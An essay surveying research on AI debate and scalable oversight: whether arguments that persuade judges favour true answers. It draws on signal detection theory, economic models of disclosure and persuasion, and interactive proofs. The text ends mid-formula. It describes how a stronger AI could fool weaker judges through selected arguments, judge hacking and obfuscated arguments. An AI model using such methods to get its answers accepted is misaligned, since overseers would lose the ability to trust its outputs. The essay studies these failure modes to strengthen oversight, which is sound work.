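# Does persuasiveness track truth as judges become more capable? The evidence

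## The assumption and how it can be tested

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems when people cannot easily check the results of their tasks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes scalable oversight methods as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. Several of these methods end with a judge, either a person or a model, deciding whether a claim or an answer is correct, usually after hearing arguments about it. The arguments come from a system that may know more or reason better than the judge, so the method works only if the arguments that persuade the judge are mostly for true answers.

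The persuasiveness of an argument is how often, or how far, it moves a judge towards the position it supports. The truth advantage is how much more persuasive the same speaker's arguments are for a true position than for a false one, given equal effort. Proposals that rely on a judge assume that this advantage exists and that it becomes large enough to depend on once the judge is competent enough.

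### Why oversight relies on judges

A computer can check the results of some tasks, such as whether a program passes its tests. For others, such as creative writing or designing scientific experiments, developers rely on labels from human experts or ratings from language models (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict those scores. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that score well. A common variant replaces the people with a language-model judge, which grades the answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people giving feedback cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training will produce models that merely sound truthful.

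The best-known proposal for helping the judge is debate, set out in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). The paper starts with tasks people can demonstrate themselves, then moves to tasks they can't demonstrate but can judge, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for any person to notice, but a second system can point it out. The alleged flaw may itself be bogus, so the first system needs a chance to reply. Extending this exchange gives a zero-sum game in which two AI agents answer a question, take turns making short statements, and try to win the verdict of a human judge.

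They illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If both agents are good at finding the points that matter, the judge can decide the question by settling the last point in dispute, without surveying every consideration about both places.

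Irving and colleagues argued that the usefulness of debate depends on one central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. They hoped that, if it is true, the best strategy for both agents will be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. One worry they listed was that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds much like training it to deceive.

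In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) asked, "Are people good enough as judges?" They hypothesized that optimal play in debate, meaning the argument most convincing to a human, yields true and useful answers. They noted that a biased judge who is willing to adjust may end up less biased after a debate, but a judge who welcomes statements that confirm a prejudice gives the debaters a reason to make more of them.

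### Three versions of the assumption

Different writers have different things in mind when they expect competent judges to be safe from falsehood, and the evidence bears on each differently.

In the threshold version, falsehoods stop persuading once the judge passes some level of competence. Irving and colleagues inferred such a level from a mathematical result about debate with idealised judges. Above it, debate would be limited by practically nothing except what the debaters can do. Irving and Askell also expected "threshold behavior", with debate working for judges above the threshold and failing for those below, but they called this only an intuition. They wrote that the zone between failure and success might be very wide, or that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

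A more modest, gradual version of the assumption is that each gain in competence helps somewhat. Many of the practical remedies that Irving and Askell suggested, such as training judges, selecting the better ones and letting them work in teams, require only this version. But it doesn't imply a level of competence at which a judge can stop being on guard. Speakers improve too, so the capability gap, the difference in ability between speaker and judge, can widen even while the judge slowly improves.

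According to the opponent version, truth wins only when somebody argues back. A rival has a motive to expose the lie, and the judge needs just enough competence to recognise the exposure. But Irving and colleagues noted that if one debater is much stronger, it may be able to lie in ways that the other cannot refute. Misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer even when the debaters are evenly matched. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) took this possibility as its starting point. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues still describe it as a central premise of debate that truthful arguments are easier to defend under adversarial scrutiny.

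In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the researcher Samuel Bowman treated the judge and the opponent as partly redundant safeguards. The judge should not settle on an answer until someone has made a fully satisfactory case for it, even if one debater has plainly performed better. The opponent should attack every claim that enters the judge's reasoning. Bowman wanted both because a judge without an opponent would need to reason almost infallibly.

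Experiments can separate these versions by changing one thing at a time. Researchers can test the threshold and gradual versions by making the judge more competent while keeping the same speaker, and test the third by adding an opponent while keeping the same judge.

### What makes a judge competent

Judge competence is how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. It depends on at least four things: knowledge of the subject, reasoning skill, effort, and access to the evidence. A doctor with no time to read a patient's notes has the knowledge but can't put in the effort. A careful layperson who isn't allowed to see the notes has reasoning skill and makes the effort but lacks the evidence.

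The abilities that make a judge capable need not improve together. Irving and Askell stressed that the ability to judge arguments differs from knowledge, and pointed to evidence that expertise in one field often fails to carry over to another. They thought the skill of judging arguments might carry over where expertise does not, but that this would need to be tested. They also listed bias as a cause of error separate from missing knowledge and limited mental capacity. More knowledge does not obviously correct belief bias, for example, which is the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes.

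Experiments usually manipulate what the judge can see, since that is easier than manipulating how well the judge reasons. In 2018 AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks of interest, so Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters information hidden from the judge, as a substitute for better reasoning. Michael and colleagues did this with long science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, where no passage is hidden and the judge is a weaker model than the debaters. A debater can make up for missing evidence by quoting the decisive sentence, but a judge who cannot follow a proof gains much less from seeing more of it.

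### Found arguments and selected arguments

How often a judge accepts a false argument depends on where the argument came from. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of the false arguments that people happen to make. A speaker who drafts a hundred such arguments, each with an independent 2% chance of success, and can tell which one will work, will have at least one that succeeds about 87% of the time, even though the judge is no less competent.

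AI systems can easily search in this way. Bowman described two methods. The first samples several arguments and keeps the one that most sways an AI judge. The second is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for winning. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the same point about AI-written research: optimisation pressure concentrates the remaining mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. The extreme case is judge hacking, in which a trained model wins approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

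Selection helps honest speakers too, since they can also search for their most convincing case. A test should show whether truth keeps its advantage when both sides search equally hard. Irving and Askell therefore asked whether the *winning* strategy is honest. They warned that an experiment with randomly chosen debaters might find that honesty wins and miss the lies that practised debaters would learn to tell. Human volunteers who dislike lying or do it clumsily can also bias the result towards honesty. Michael and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so they withheld each round's speeches from the judge until both had arrived.

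A majority vote over more judges cancels mistakes that differ from person to person but reinforces those that most people share, which a speaker can still exploit. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies systematic human error as a weak point for debate, and Bowman left open whether human judges have blind spots that no amount of training removes.

### Debate and consultancy

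To find out what an opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single speaker argues for one answer, right or wrong, and a judge decides. In Michael and colleagues' version, the judge sees two possible answers, and the consultant argues for one chosen at random, which is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions and chooses when to stop. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the total amount of argument per round is the same in both formats. Judges report a probability for each answer and lose a small part of their score for every extra round.

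Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with one unreliable expert advising one non-expert. It also resembles ordinary use of AI, since, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. Kenton and colleagues added a baseline in which the judge answers with no help. Without it, an experiment could show that debate beats consultancy but not whether either is better than no help.

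The judge's accuracy depends partly on who chooses the consultant's side. If the consultant's answer is assigned at random, a judge who always accepts it will be right 50% of the time. If the consultant argues for its own answer and is right 90% of the time, the same judge will score 90%. Elasky and colleagues used the second arrangement, called open consultancy, and compared it with a form of debate in which a proposer defends its own solution and a critic agrees or disagrees. Their consultant never has to defend an answer it would not have given, so the comparison better isolates the critic's contribution.

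Neither format by itself separates the effect of truth from the effect of good rhetoric. Liu and colleagues separated them using detective stories with known culprits. They gave the same rhetorical devices sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. If judges shift toward whichever side has the devices, correctness does not explain the shift.

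### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

A judge may accept more wrong answers either because it has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or because it has become more willing to say "correct". Signal detection theory separates these two causes. The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of correctness, which is stronger on average for correct answers than for wrong ones, and that the judge accepts an answer whenever this impression exceeds some cut-off.

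Let *H* be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *F* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, which is the false acceptance rate. The function *z* converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion of the curve below it. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

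*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The first quantity, *d′*, measures discrimination. It is zero for a judge who cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones and grows as the two become easier to separate. The second, *c*, measures the acceptance threshold, which is different from the threshold of competence discussed above. It is zero when the judge favours neither verdict and negative when the judge leans towards "correct".

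If a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, then *d′* = 0.842 − (−0.524) ≈ 1.37 and *c* ≈ −0.16. Suppose that adding a plausible explanation to every answer raises acceptance to 90% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones.

| | Answers alone | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (*H*) | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted (*F*) | 30% | 45% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 1.37 | 1.41 |
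| Acceptance threshold (*c*) | −0.16 | −0.58 |
| Overall accuracy, if 50% of answers are correct | 75% | 72.5% |
| Overall accuracy, if 60% are correct | 76% | 76% |
| Overall accuracy, if 80% are correct | 78% | 83% |

The judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones has barely changed, but its threshold for accepting an answer has dropped, so it now accepts 50% more wrong answers. Overall accuracy hardly changes because the judge also accepts more correct answers. The two effects cancel exactly when 60% of the answers are correct, and the judge appears to have improved when 80% are correct.

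This happens with real judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers about images. When explanations were attached to the answers, the judges' average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but the rate at which they rejected wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points. On average, the judges became clearly more willing to accept answers, while their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones showed no clear change.

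Elasky and colleagues point out that, in training, accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is good enough, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. A judge can always accept fewer wrong answers by becoming stricter, but it may then reject many correct ones. With *d′* at 1.41, a judge strict enough to accept only 5% of wrong answers would accept only about 41% of correct ones.

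Stanislaw and Todorov note that *d′* is independent of the threshold only if the judge's impressions are normally distributed with equal spread for correct and wrong answers, which can be checked with graded ratings but not with yes-or-no verdicts. Accuracy is itself a measure of discrimination when a judge must choose between two answers, exactly one of them correct, and has no prior leaning towards either. A two-sided debate can meet these conditions. In consultancy, only one answer has an advocate, so a judge's general readiness to believe the speaker can be mistaken for a judgment about the answer.

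## Fully rational judges facing interested speakers

Economists have studied an extreme case of a capable judge, one who never makes a reasoning error. This judge draws every conclusion the evidence supports and knows what the speaker wants, but may lack evidence the speaker has. If even this judge accepts falsehoods, better reasoning alone cannot keep real judges from accepting them.

### When silence counts as evidence

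The most favourable result concerns speakers who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can print the exact number on the box, something vague but true such as "at least three", or nothing. Lying is pointless, because anyone can count the apples later and hold the seller to a guarantee.

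A seller with 100 apples will say so on the label, since no other label could fetch a better price. An unlabelled box therefore holds at most 99. A seller with 99 then does better by saying so than by being taken for someone with fewer, and the same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and so on down. Buyers end up assuming that an unlabelled box is empty and that a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six. Economists call this process unravelling, and it leads the seller to tell the whole truth, even if the seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again.

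Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who holds several facts about a product and can report or conceal each of them. Write *x* for the facts, *r*(*x*) for the salesman's report and *θ* for the quality of the product. The salesman could always disclose everything, so he will choose another report only if it leaves the buyer expecting at least as much:

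E[*θ* | *x*] ≤ E[*θ* | *r*(*x*)] for every *x*

A rational buyer's expectations are right on average, so both sides of the inequality have the same average, E[*θ*]. Since one side is never smaller than the other, the two must be equal everywhere. The buyer therefore never overestimates the product. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is as bad as it could be, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism."

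This is the purest case of the threshold version of the assumption. The judge must know that the speaker has the evidence and which conclusion favors the speaker, and must be able to check whatever the speaker reports. The judge doesn't also need an opponent to expose the speaker or a way to find the facts alone. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

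Some facts are too hard to convey. Grossman gives the example of a doctor whose contribution to ulcer research would take four years of medical training to explain. The doctor could claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient would understand but couldn't check. A person overseeing a more capable AI system is often in the patient's position. Grossman's remedy for hidden quality is a warranty on something the buyer can observe, such as whether a car breaks down. Buyers then take anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them.

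### What an opponent can replace

Suppose the buyer infers nothing from the seller's silence. A seller who knows of a defect will keep quiet, and the buyer will pay too much. But a rival who gains if the sale falls through will reveal the defect. When two speakers want opposite things, every relevant fact helps one of them, so the judge can learn it without having to interpret silence.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when competition works this way. If the judge is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the speakers' preferences, competition may be unnecessary. If the judge lacks either quality, competition is not generally sufficient. But competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for sophistication and prior knowledge when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, or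 when the judge is trying to advance the speakers' welfare. In other settings the judge needs both competing speakers and a sceptical attitude.

This supports the opponent version of the assumption, at least for verifiable facts. Debate is the favourable case because its two speakers have exactly opposed interests. Two speakers who both want the judge to say yes, such as salesmen on the same commission, have no reason to expose each other.

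Adding speakers can also leave the judge knowing less. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, showed that this can happen when speakers lose something by disclosing verifiable information. Under some conditions, each speaker then discloses less when it expects the others to disclose more. When speakers instead lose something by concealing or falsifying information, openness by one encourages openness by the others. A debate format should therefore penalize hiding evidence and make evidence easy to produce.

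### Where disclosure fails

Unravelling stops when the judge cannot tell whether the speaker has anything to disclose. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the seller has proof of it 75% of the time. In equilibrium, sellers who have proof disclose it only if their product's quality is at least 33.3. Half of the silent sellers have no proof, and their products average 50, while the other half are hiding proof, and their products average 16.7. A rational buyer therefore values a silent seller's product at 33.3, so sellers with proof of lower quality do better by staying silent.

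The buyer is right on average but may be badly wrong about a particular product. If a seller withholds proof that a product's quality is 5, the buyer estimates it at 33. The buyer makes the same estimate when an honest seller has a product of quality 90 but no proof. Better reasoning cannot help, because the buyer has already drawn every available inference, but knowing more about what proof the seller has can. If sellers have proof 99% of the time, only those with products below about 9 can hide their quality.

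When speakers end up disclosing everything, a judge learns as much from a hostile speaker as from a friendly one. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that this can fail when the judge is unsure what the speaker knows. The judge then does strictly better with a speaker whose interests are closer to the judge's own, unless the only speakers who stay silent are those at the very end of the scale.

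Disclosure can also fail because the judge can't take in all the evidence. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a fixed number of the salesman's facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts up to that limit, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer isn't misled, but doesn't learn what the unreported facts are.

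The loss in accuracy can be large. Suppose a claim is true half the time, and ten independent facts bear on it. Each fact supports the claim with probability 70% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. A rational judge who sees all ten facts will be right about 90% of the time, and one who sees three chosen at random will be right about 78% of the time. If the speaker picks the three, the judge will be right 69% of the time, because even a false claim has at least three supporting facts in 62% of cases. A rational judge who sees three supporting facts takes this into account and puts the chance that the claim is true at only 62%. A judge who mistook them for a random sample would put it at 93%.

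The problem is even worse when the judge cannot verify what the speaker says. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a speaker who can send any message, true or false, without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. Suppose the truth is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and the speaker wants the judge's estimate to be 10 points too high. If the judge believed exact claims, the speaker would add 10 to every number, and if the judge subtracted 10 to correct for this, the speaker would add 20.

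Only vague messages can be credible. In this example the speaker can credibly convey at most whether the number is below or above 30, and the judge will then estimate 15 or 65. A speaker who knows that the number is 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is midway between the two, so both messages are equally attractive. Speakers with lower numbers prefer the first message and those with higher numbers prefer the second. If the speaker wanted the estimate to be 25 or more points too high, the judge could learn nothing from any message.

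A more extreme case is a speaker rewarded only for getting an answer accepted, who wants the same verdict whether the answer is right or wrong. If some message made acceptance more likely, the speaker would send it in both cases. The judge must therefore accept right and wrong answers equally often, and the truth advantage is zero however well the judge reasons. Adding an opponent doesn't change this if neither side can offer anything the judge can check. The two speakers have the same possible messages and the same rewards whichever answer is right, so neither benefits from the truth. For debate to favor the truth, the judge must be able to check at least one step, such as the last point in dispute in the holiday example.

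### The prosecutor's investigation

A speaker who must honestly report everything it finds can still choose what to look for. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two errors equally bad. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts, but the law requires him to report the full results. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

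With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, the judge convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can double that figure. His best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and it also does so for three in seven innocent defendants. Among 100 defendants, it gives these results:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
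| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the investigation points to guilt, the probability of guilt is 30/60, or 50%. The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and by assumption convicts. The prosecutor could break the tie by having the investigation implicate slightly fewer innocent people. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, half of them innocent, despite knowing that only 30% of all defendants are guilty.

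The judge's beliefs are still correct on average. The judge's estimate is 50% in 60% of cases and zero in the other 40%, which averages to the 30% the judge started with (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). This holds for any investigation, because a rational judge cannot expect new evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction. If the judge expected to be more convinced of guilt tomorrow, they should already be more convinced today.

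The verdict, however, switches from acquittal to conviction when the judge's belief in guilt reaches 50%, rather than changing in proportion to the belief. The prosecutor gains by raising the belief just to that point in as many cases as possible, and offsets this with cases in which the judge becomes certain of innocence. The additional certainty loses him no convictions, since the judge would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

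True charges have an advantage here, since the judge convicts every guilty defendant but only 43% of innocent ones. Yet the investigation does not make the judge more accurate. With it, the judge gets 70 verdicts in 100 right (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as by acquitting everyone. Rationality guarantees that the judge does no worse on average with the evidence than without it, but not that the judge does better or that most of the claims the judge accepts are true.

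Rationality does limit how often a speaker can win. If the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least *t*, and begins with a lower probability *p*, the conviction rate cannot exceed *p*/*t*, because a rational judge's average belief after the investigation must equal *p*. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a speaker gains at least as much in their model as in any other way of communicating with the same rational judge, so eloquence cannot raise this limit. The next table shows how the prosecutor's best result changes with the judge's standard of proof.

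| Probability of guilt needed to convict | Defendants convicted | Innocent share of those convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 75% | 40% | 25% | 90% |
| 90% | 33.3% | 10% | 96.7% |
| 99% | 30.3% | 1% | 99.7% |

The judge reasons equally well in every row. The verdicts improve because the prosecutor must run a more informative investigation to meet a stricter standard. In the signal detection example, the quality of the answers was fixed, so a stricter judge rejected many correct ones. Here, a stricter standard prevents no correct convictions, but only because the prosecutor can produce better evidence and knows which standard he must meet.

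Changing the prosecutor's reward could also remove his advantage. If the reward rose linearly with the judge's stated probability of guilt, every investigation would bring him the same reward on average. This is a reason to ask judges for probabilities, as Michael and colleagues did, although a prosecutor rewarded this way would also have no reason to investigate thoroughly.

The example depends on the prosecutor committing to report whatever he finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic in some settings, such as drug trials, where researchers must register their designs before they collect data. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the assumption. In its example, a central bank issues a report that a political leader can sometimes replace with a message of her choice, and the reader cannot tell when this has happened.

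Suppose the prosecutor can tamper in this way, replacing the result with a finding of guilt in some fraction of cases, and that this fraction is the same for guilty and innocent defendants. If it is at most three in seven, he can still reach a 60% conviction rate by designing an official investigation that implicates fewer innocent people. Above that level, even a perfectly accurate official investigation cannot make a finding of guilt credible enough for the judge to convict, so the judge acquits everyone.

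### Do people read silence as bad news?

Unravelling requires judges to be suspicious of withheld information and speakers to expect that suspicion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in the laboratory with a simple game in which a sender has private information and a receiver must respond to what the sender discloses or withholds. They also asked senders how they thought receivers would act, and receivers what they believed about the information senders had withheld.

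The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Their actions matched their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant rather than simply failing to act on what they knew.

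A small example shows how such a mistake can last. Suppose the hidden number is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The sender wants a high guess and the receiver wants an accurate one. A fully rational receiver would treat silence as a 1, but one who is only partly sceptical might guess 2.25. Senders with a 1 or a 2 will then stay silent. Their numbers average 1.5, so the receiver's guess will be 50% too high on average.

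If the receiver learns the hidden number after every round, the guess should fall towards 1.5. Senders with a 2 will then start to disclose, and silence will come to mean a 1. Without that information, nothing corrects the receiver's mistake. Jin and colleagues likewise report insufficient scepticism only for receivers who had no repeated feedback. This feedback is hardest to provide on questions whose answers nobody can check afterwards, which are also the questions where overseers need it most.

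## Judges who can check only a little

The judges in these economic models reason perfectly but may lack evidence. Computer scientists have studied judges who may look at anything but have time to check only a small part of it. Under the right rules, some of these judges can safely question a speaker far more capable than themselves.

### Soundness

In an interactive proof, a powerful speaker whom the judge does not trust tries to convince a weak judge that a statement is true. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, describe two requirements. If the statement is true, the judge should accept it. If it is false, the judge should reject it with high probability, whatever the speaker does. Computer scientists call the second property soundness:

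Pr[the judge accepts] ≤ *s*, for every false statement and every speaker

In a standard classroom example, a speaker tells a colour-blind judge that two balls, which look identical to the judge, have different colours. The judge hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the colours differ, the speaker always knows. If they are the same, the speaker can only guess, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the judge therefore has good reason to believe the colours differ, despite being unable to see the difference.

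Soundness limits the false acceptance rate to *s* even for the best argument any speaker could find, because no speaker can predict the judge's coin tosses. This is a much stronger guarantee than a low rate on ordinary arguments. Some proofs keep it against speakers with unlimited computing power, but others are sound only against speakers with realistic computing power, so a large enough capability gap could break them.

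### Halving a disagreement

Debate extends the idea to two speakers. Suppose Alice says that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 500,000, and Bob says it doesn't. The judge has time to do a few additions and look up one number, but not to add up the list. Alice gives a total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two totals add up to 500,000. If Alice's overall total is wrong, at least one of her half-totals must be wrong, and Bob points to it. They repeat this with the half Bob chose, and after ten halvings only one number is left, which the judge looks up.

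If Alice's total is wrong, Bob can always lead the judge to a number she misreported, but if she has told the truth throughout, every path he can choose ends at a number she reported correctly. Without Bob, the judge would have to choose halves at random and would find a lie about a single number only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

Irving and colleagues used the same method to settle how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, with a judge who only adds, subtracts and finally tests one number. They also proved a general result. Their judge is an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, it can answer only easy questions. With one speaker, it can also handle questions whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them, such as a large sudoku. With two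 speakers taking turns, Alice can win on question *q* if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, for every reply *x*₁ by Bob, she has a further statement *x*₂, and so on until the judge rules for her. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding which player should win a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Two perfect players can settle this by playing the game, and the judge only needs to know the rules and count the score.

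The theorem assumes that the speakers have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The judge can be much less capable than the speakers but must never make a mistake, and the judge's procedure has to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues described these results as "analogies only", since they didn't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

The judge also needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks that step. For a computation with *m* simple steps, the judge reads at most log₂ *m* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. Most of these bits identify the step Bob chose, and the last three are the disputed result and its two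 inputs. This result also assumes speakers with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no errors.

### What the second speaker is for

For ordinary computations, one speaker is enough. A 1992 theorem shows that interactive proofs with a single speaker also cover all of PSPACE. But those proofs require the whole computation to be written as an explicit mathematical procedure, and nobody can write out human judgment that way. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract in which a passage counts as correct if a human expert would approve it. Computer scientists model the expert as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect.

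As Chen and colleagues report, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that single-speaker proofs cannot cover every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, a judge working alone has to check them all. Debate avoids this because an opponent can point to a wrong answer. But it assumes that the two speakers have equal ability and that one of them is truthful.

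Chen and colleagues show that a judge does not need the opponent if the computation is robust, meaning that a small share of wrong answers would not change the result. The judge can then check answers at random. If a speaker would have to falsify at least 5% of the answers to change the result, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a false one. The number of checks needed depends on that percentage and hardly on the contract's length.

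### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob's task in the addition example is easy because he can add up each half himself. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, described work with human debaters on harder questions. One expert honestly defended the correct answer, and another defended a clearly worse one. The goal was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. In a follow-up the same year, Barnes described a way for the dishonest side to win, which researchers now call the obfuscated arguments problem.

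The dishonest speaker supports a false conclusion with a long series of plausible steps. At least one step must be wrong, but the speaker doesn't need to know which. The opponent may be certain that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the bad step. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an opponent in this position who can do no better than guess at random. If one step in a hundred is wrong, a guess succeeds 1% of the time. If each step rests on another hundred, and the bad step again has one error beneath it, the chance of guessing correctly both times is one in 10,000.

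A claim about prime numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose Alice says that a certain 600-digit number is prime. Bob's computer can show within seconds that it isn't, using a test that doesn't reveal its factors. Alice argues that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these statements is false, but Bob would have to find a factor to know which, and that could take centuries. He could win by leading the judge through his own test instead, if the rules let him, but for many arguments about history or policy there is no comparable test.

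The judge has made no mistake, since every step brought up for checking was correct. The judge also cannot accept Bob's bare claim that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could then defeat any long, correct argument by making the same claim. A more competent judge would help only by finding a flaw that the stronger speakers had missed.

### Sparing the opponent the search

One reply is to restrict debate to questions on which the honest speaker can always find the flaw with a realistic amount of computing. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one speaker, Alice, records her steps as she works through a procedure that a very patient person could follow in principle, consulting human judgment where needed. The other speaker, Bob, can work through the same procedure to find where her record goes wrong, and the judge checks only that point. The speaker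 arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward, even when limited to polynomial time.

However, the speakers must be able to carry out the whole procedure. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out how quickly this becomes infeasible when each question breaks down into smaller ones. If every question has 99 parts, five levels of questions produce about 9.5 billion at the bottom. The speakers would have to work through all of them, even though the judge may need to answer only one.

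Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave Bob an easier task. Alice again breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks an estimate that she considers too high or too low, and the debate moves to that smaller claim. Suppose one of a hundred smaller claims is false and neither speaker knows which. Bob can give each a 99% chance of being true, and Alice cannot tell which one he has misjudged, so she no longer benefits from not knowing where the flaw is.

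This works only if the conclusion is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change it. Suppose a conclusion depends on a hundred independent steps all being true. It has a 37% chance of being true if each step has a 99% chance, and a 90% chance if each step has a 99.9% chance. Bob can't be expected to tell 99% from 99.9%, so Alice must find an argument that depends less on such small differences. Li and colleagues note two further weaknesses. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on how Alice cheats.

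Li and colleagues designed a protocol without either weakness, for the same class of stable problems. If Bob objects that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of her smaller claims at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and she must defend it in the same way.

In one example, a claim counts as justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If Alice lists 66 such papers but the claim is unjustified, at most 49 of them qualify, so she is wrong about at least 17. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding an error. If she lists only 50, there may be just one error, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

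| Alice's argument | Errors needed to change the result | Chance that one random pick finds an error | Chance after three levels of such arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 26% | 1 in 59 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 steps of a proof hold | 1 | 1% | 1 in 970,299 |

The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, written *ρ*. Call a set *B* of smaller claims sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change her conclusion. Bob gives each smaller claim a weight *tᵢ* ≥ 0, making the total as small as possible while every sensitive set keeps a combined weight of at least 1:

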